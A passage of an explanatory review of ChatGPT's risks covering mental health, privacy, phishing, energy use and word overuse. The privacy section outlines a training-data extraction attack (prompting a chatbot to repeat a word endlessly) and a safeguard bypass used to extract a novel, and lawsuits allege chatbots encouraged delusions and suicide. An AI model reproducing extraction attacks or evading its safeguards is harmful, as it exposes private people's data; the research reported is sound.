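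Even if the average effect is near zero, a few people could be seriously harmed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT causes or worsens distress.

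Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

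The trials don't show that chatbots generally isolate people, at least within a month of fairly light use. The effects of heavy use over several years can't yet be measured, and the risk to vulnerable users is more serious than the average results suggest.

### Privacy

Haque and Li warned that a model could reveal personal information from its training data and that a company could build profiles from users' conversations. The first risk comes mainly from pretraining, when a model can memorize passages that contain names, addresses or phone numbers.

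Later training can hide this memorization without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes produced passages from its training text. For about $200, the team collected more than 10,000 different memorized passages, some with real people's contact details. The attack produced memorized text about 150 times as often as normal use did.

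Blocking one such request doesn't remove the memorized text from the model. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1. A famous novel appears in web text far more often than a private person's details, so those details should usually be much harder to extract.

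Stored conversations may be a greater risk to most users. In March 2023, a bug let some people see the titles of other users' chats and may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of ChatGPT's paying subscribers. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, which it normally erased within 30 days. That requirement ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Haque and Li were right about the risk of exposure, but they didn't foresee that a court could override a user's decision to delete a chat.

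### Fraud and phishing

The instruction tuning that trains a model to write polite business emails also enables it to write fraudulent ones, so a scammer doesn't need a specially trained model. Developers train models to refuse requests for fraudulent emails, but a model may fail to distinguish a phishing message from an ordinary email.

In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent different kinds of phishing email to 101 volunteers. Of those who received standard phishing messages, 12% clicked a link. The rate was 54% for messages that a program researched and wrote with AI, the same as for messages by human experts. The program could prepare a personal message for each target with little human work, which may matter more to criminals than the quality of the writing.

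Developers regularly find real cases of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, using an automated chatbot and messages that people prepared with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

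Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also includes cases of scams and fraud, which the company chose because they were notable or new rather than typical. Reports like these confirm that criminals use chatbots as Haque and Li predicted, but they can't show how much fraud involves AI or whether AI has increased the total.

### Energy

Haque and Li wrote that the electricity bills for training models like GPT-3 often ran "into millions of dollars". In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's training used 1,287 megawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $129,000. Haque and Li may have confused the electricity bill with the much higher cost of renting the processors.

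A larger computation doesn't always need more energy, because hardware improves. Ettinger and colleagues' figures for the larger Olmo 3 model imply about 980,000 processor-hours of pretraining. If each processor drew 700 watts, pretraining used about 680 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is about half of GPT-3's total for more than three times as many operations. The largest commercial training runs use far more energy, but their developers rarely publish how much.

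Estimates for a single question have varied even more. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity that Google's own machines used and found that the median text prompt to Gemini took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. The processors that ran the model used 0.14 watt-hours. The rest went to other parts of the computers, machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling and other overhead.

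In 2023, Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT prompt used about 3 watt-hours, a figure that was widely repeated. He had to rely on chip specifications and assumptions about the model's size and the length of the text. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 watt-hours, based on newer chips and a model with fewer active parameters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave ChatGPT's average as 0.34 watt-hours without explaining the method. Some researchers had measured models that handled one request at a time, which uses more energy per request than processing many together, as commercial services do.

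The early estimate may have been reasonable for its time, though. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours at the start of that year. People who kept repeating the early estimate were often wrong because the systems had changed.

Google's figure excludes training, and because it is a median, it shows little about the few prompts that use the most energy. The emissions figure is also lower because Google counts the clean energy it buys. Google reports 0.023 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for the electricity used by one prompt, but the result would be about 0.08 grams using the average emissions of the local power grids.

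If ChatGPT answered 2.5 billion prompts a day, as OpenAI reported in mid-2025, at Altman's 0.34 watt-hours each, it would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, or about 0.3 terawatt-hours a year. Two days of use would consume more electricity than training GPT-3 did. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030, with AI as the main reason for the growth. Ordinary chat was only a small part of total demand, though Haque and Li were right to worry about that total. Long reasoning, video and agents that work for hours can use much more energy per request.

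### Favorite words and more uniform writing

The early surveys largely missed how chatbots are changing the way people write, an effect researchers can now measure. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) compared the words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts with trends from before ChatGPT and found that words such as "delves" had suddenly become much more common. From the size of these jumps, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Haque and Li's abstract describes their article as "delving into" ChatGPT's architecture, although one such word doesn't show how they wrote it.

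The habit may be spreading to speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used "delve" and several other words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with a chatbot's help, so this doesn't prove that people had picked up the words themselves.

Preference training is a plausible cause, because it can turn a slight preference among labelers into a strong tendency in the model, as in the earlier example of the two poems. Even if labelers choose a sentence with "delve" over the version without it only 52% of the time, the best policy with InstructGPT's beta would multiply the odds of using "delve" there by about 55.

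*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) investigated why ChatGPT overuses 21 words. The researchers found no evidence that the training text or the model's architecture was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with a role for human feedback, but participants in their experiment seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared a base Llama model with its finished version to find words that later training had made more common. People shown versions of the same text tended to prefer the ones with those words. This is the best evidence so far that preference training contributes to the overuse. However, the finished model had also been through instruction tuning, so it's unclear from this comparison how much each stage added.

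Chatbots can also make people's writing more alike in ways that word counts don't measure. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The experiment didn't test a base model, so it can't show which training stage was responsible. The earlier finding that essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with the original GPT-3 is better evidence that post-training plays a part.
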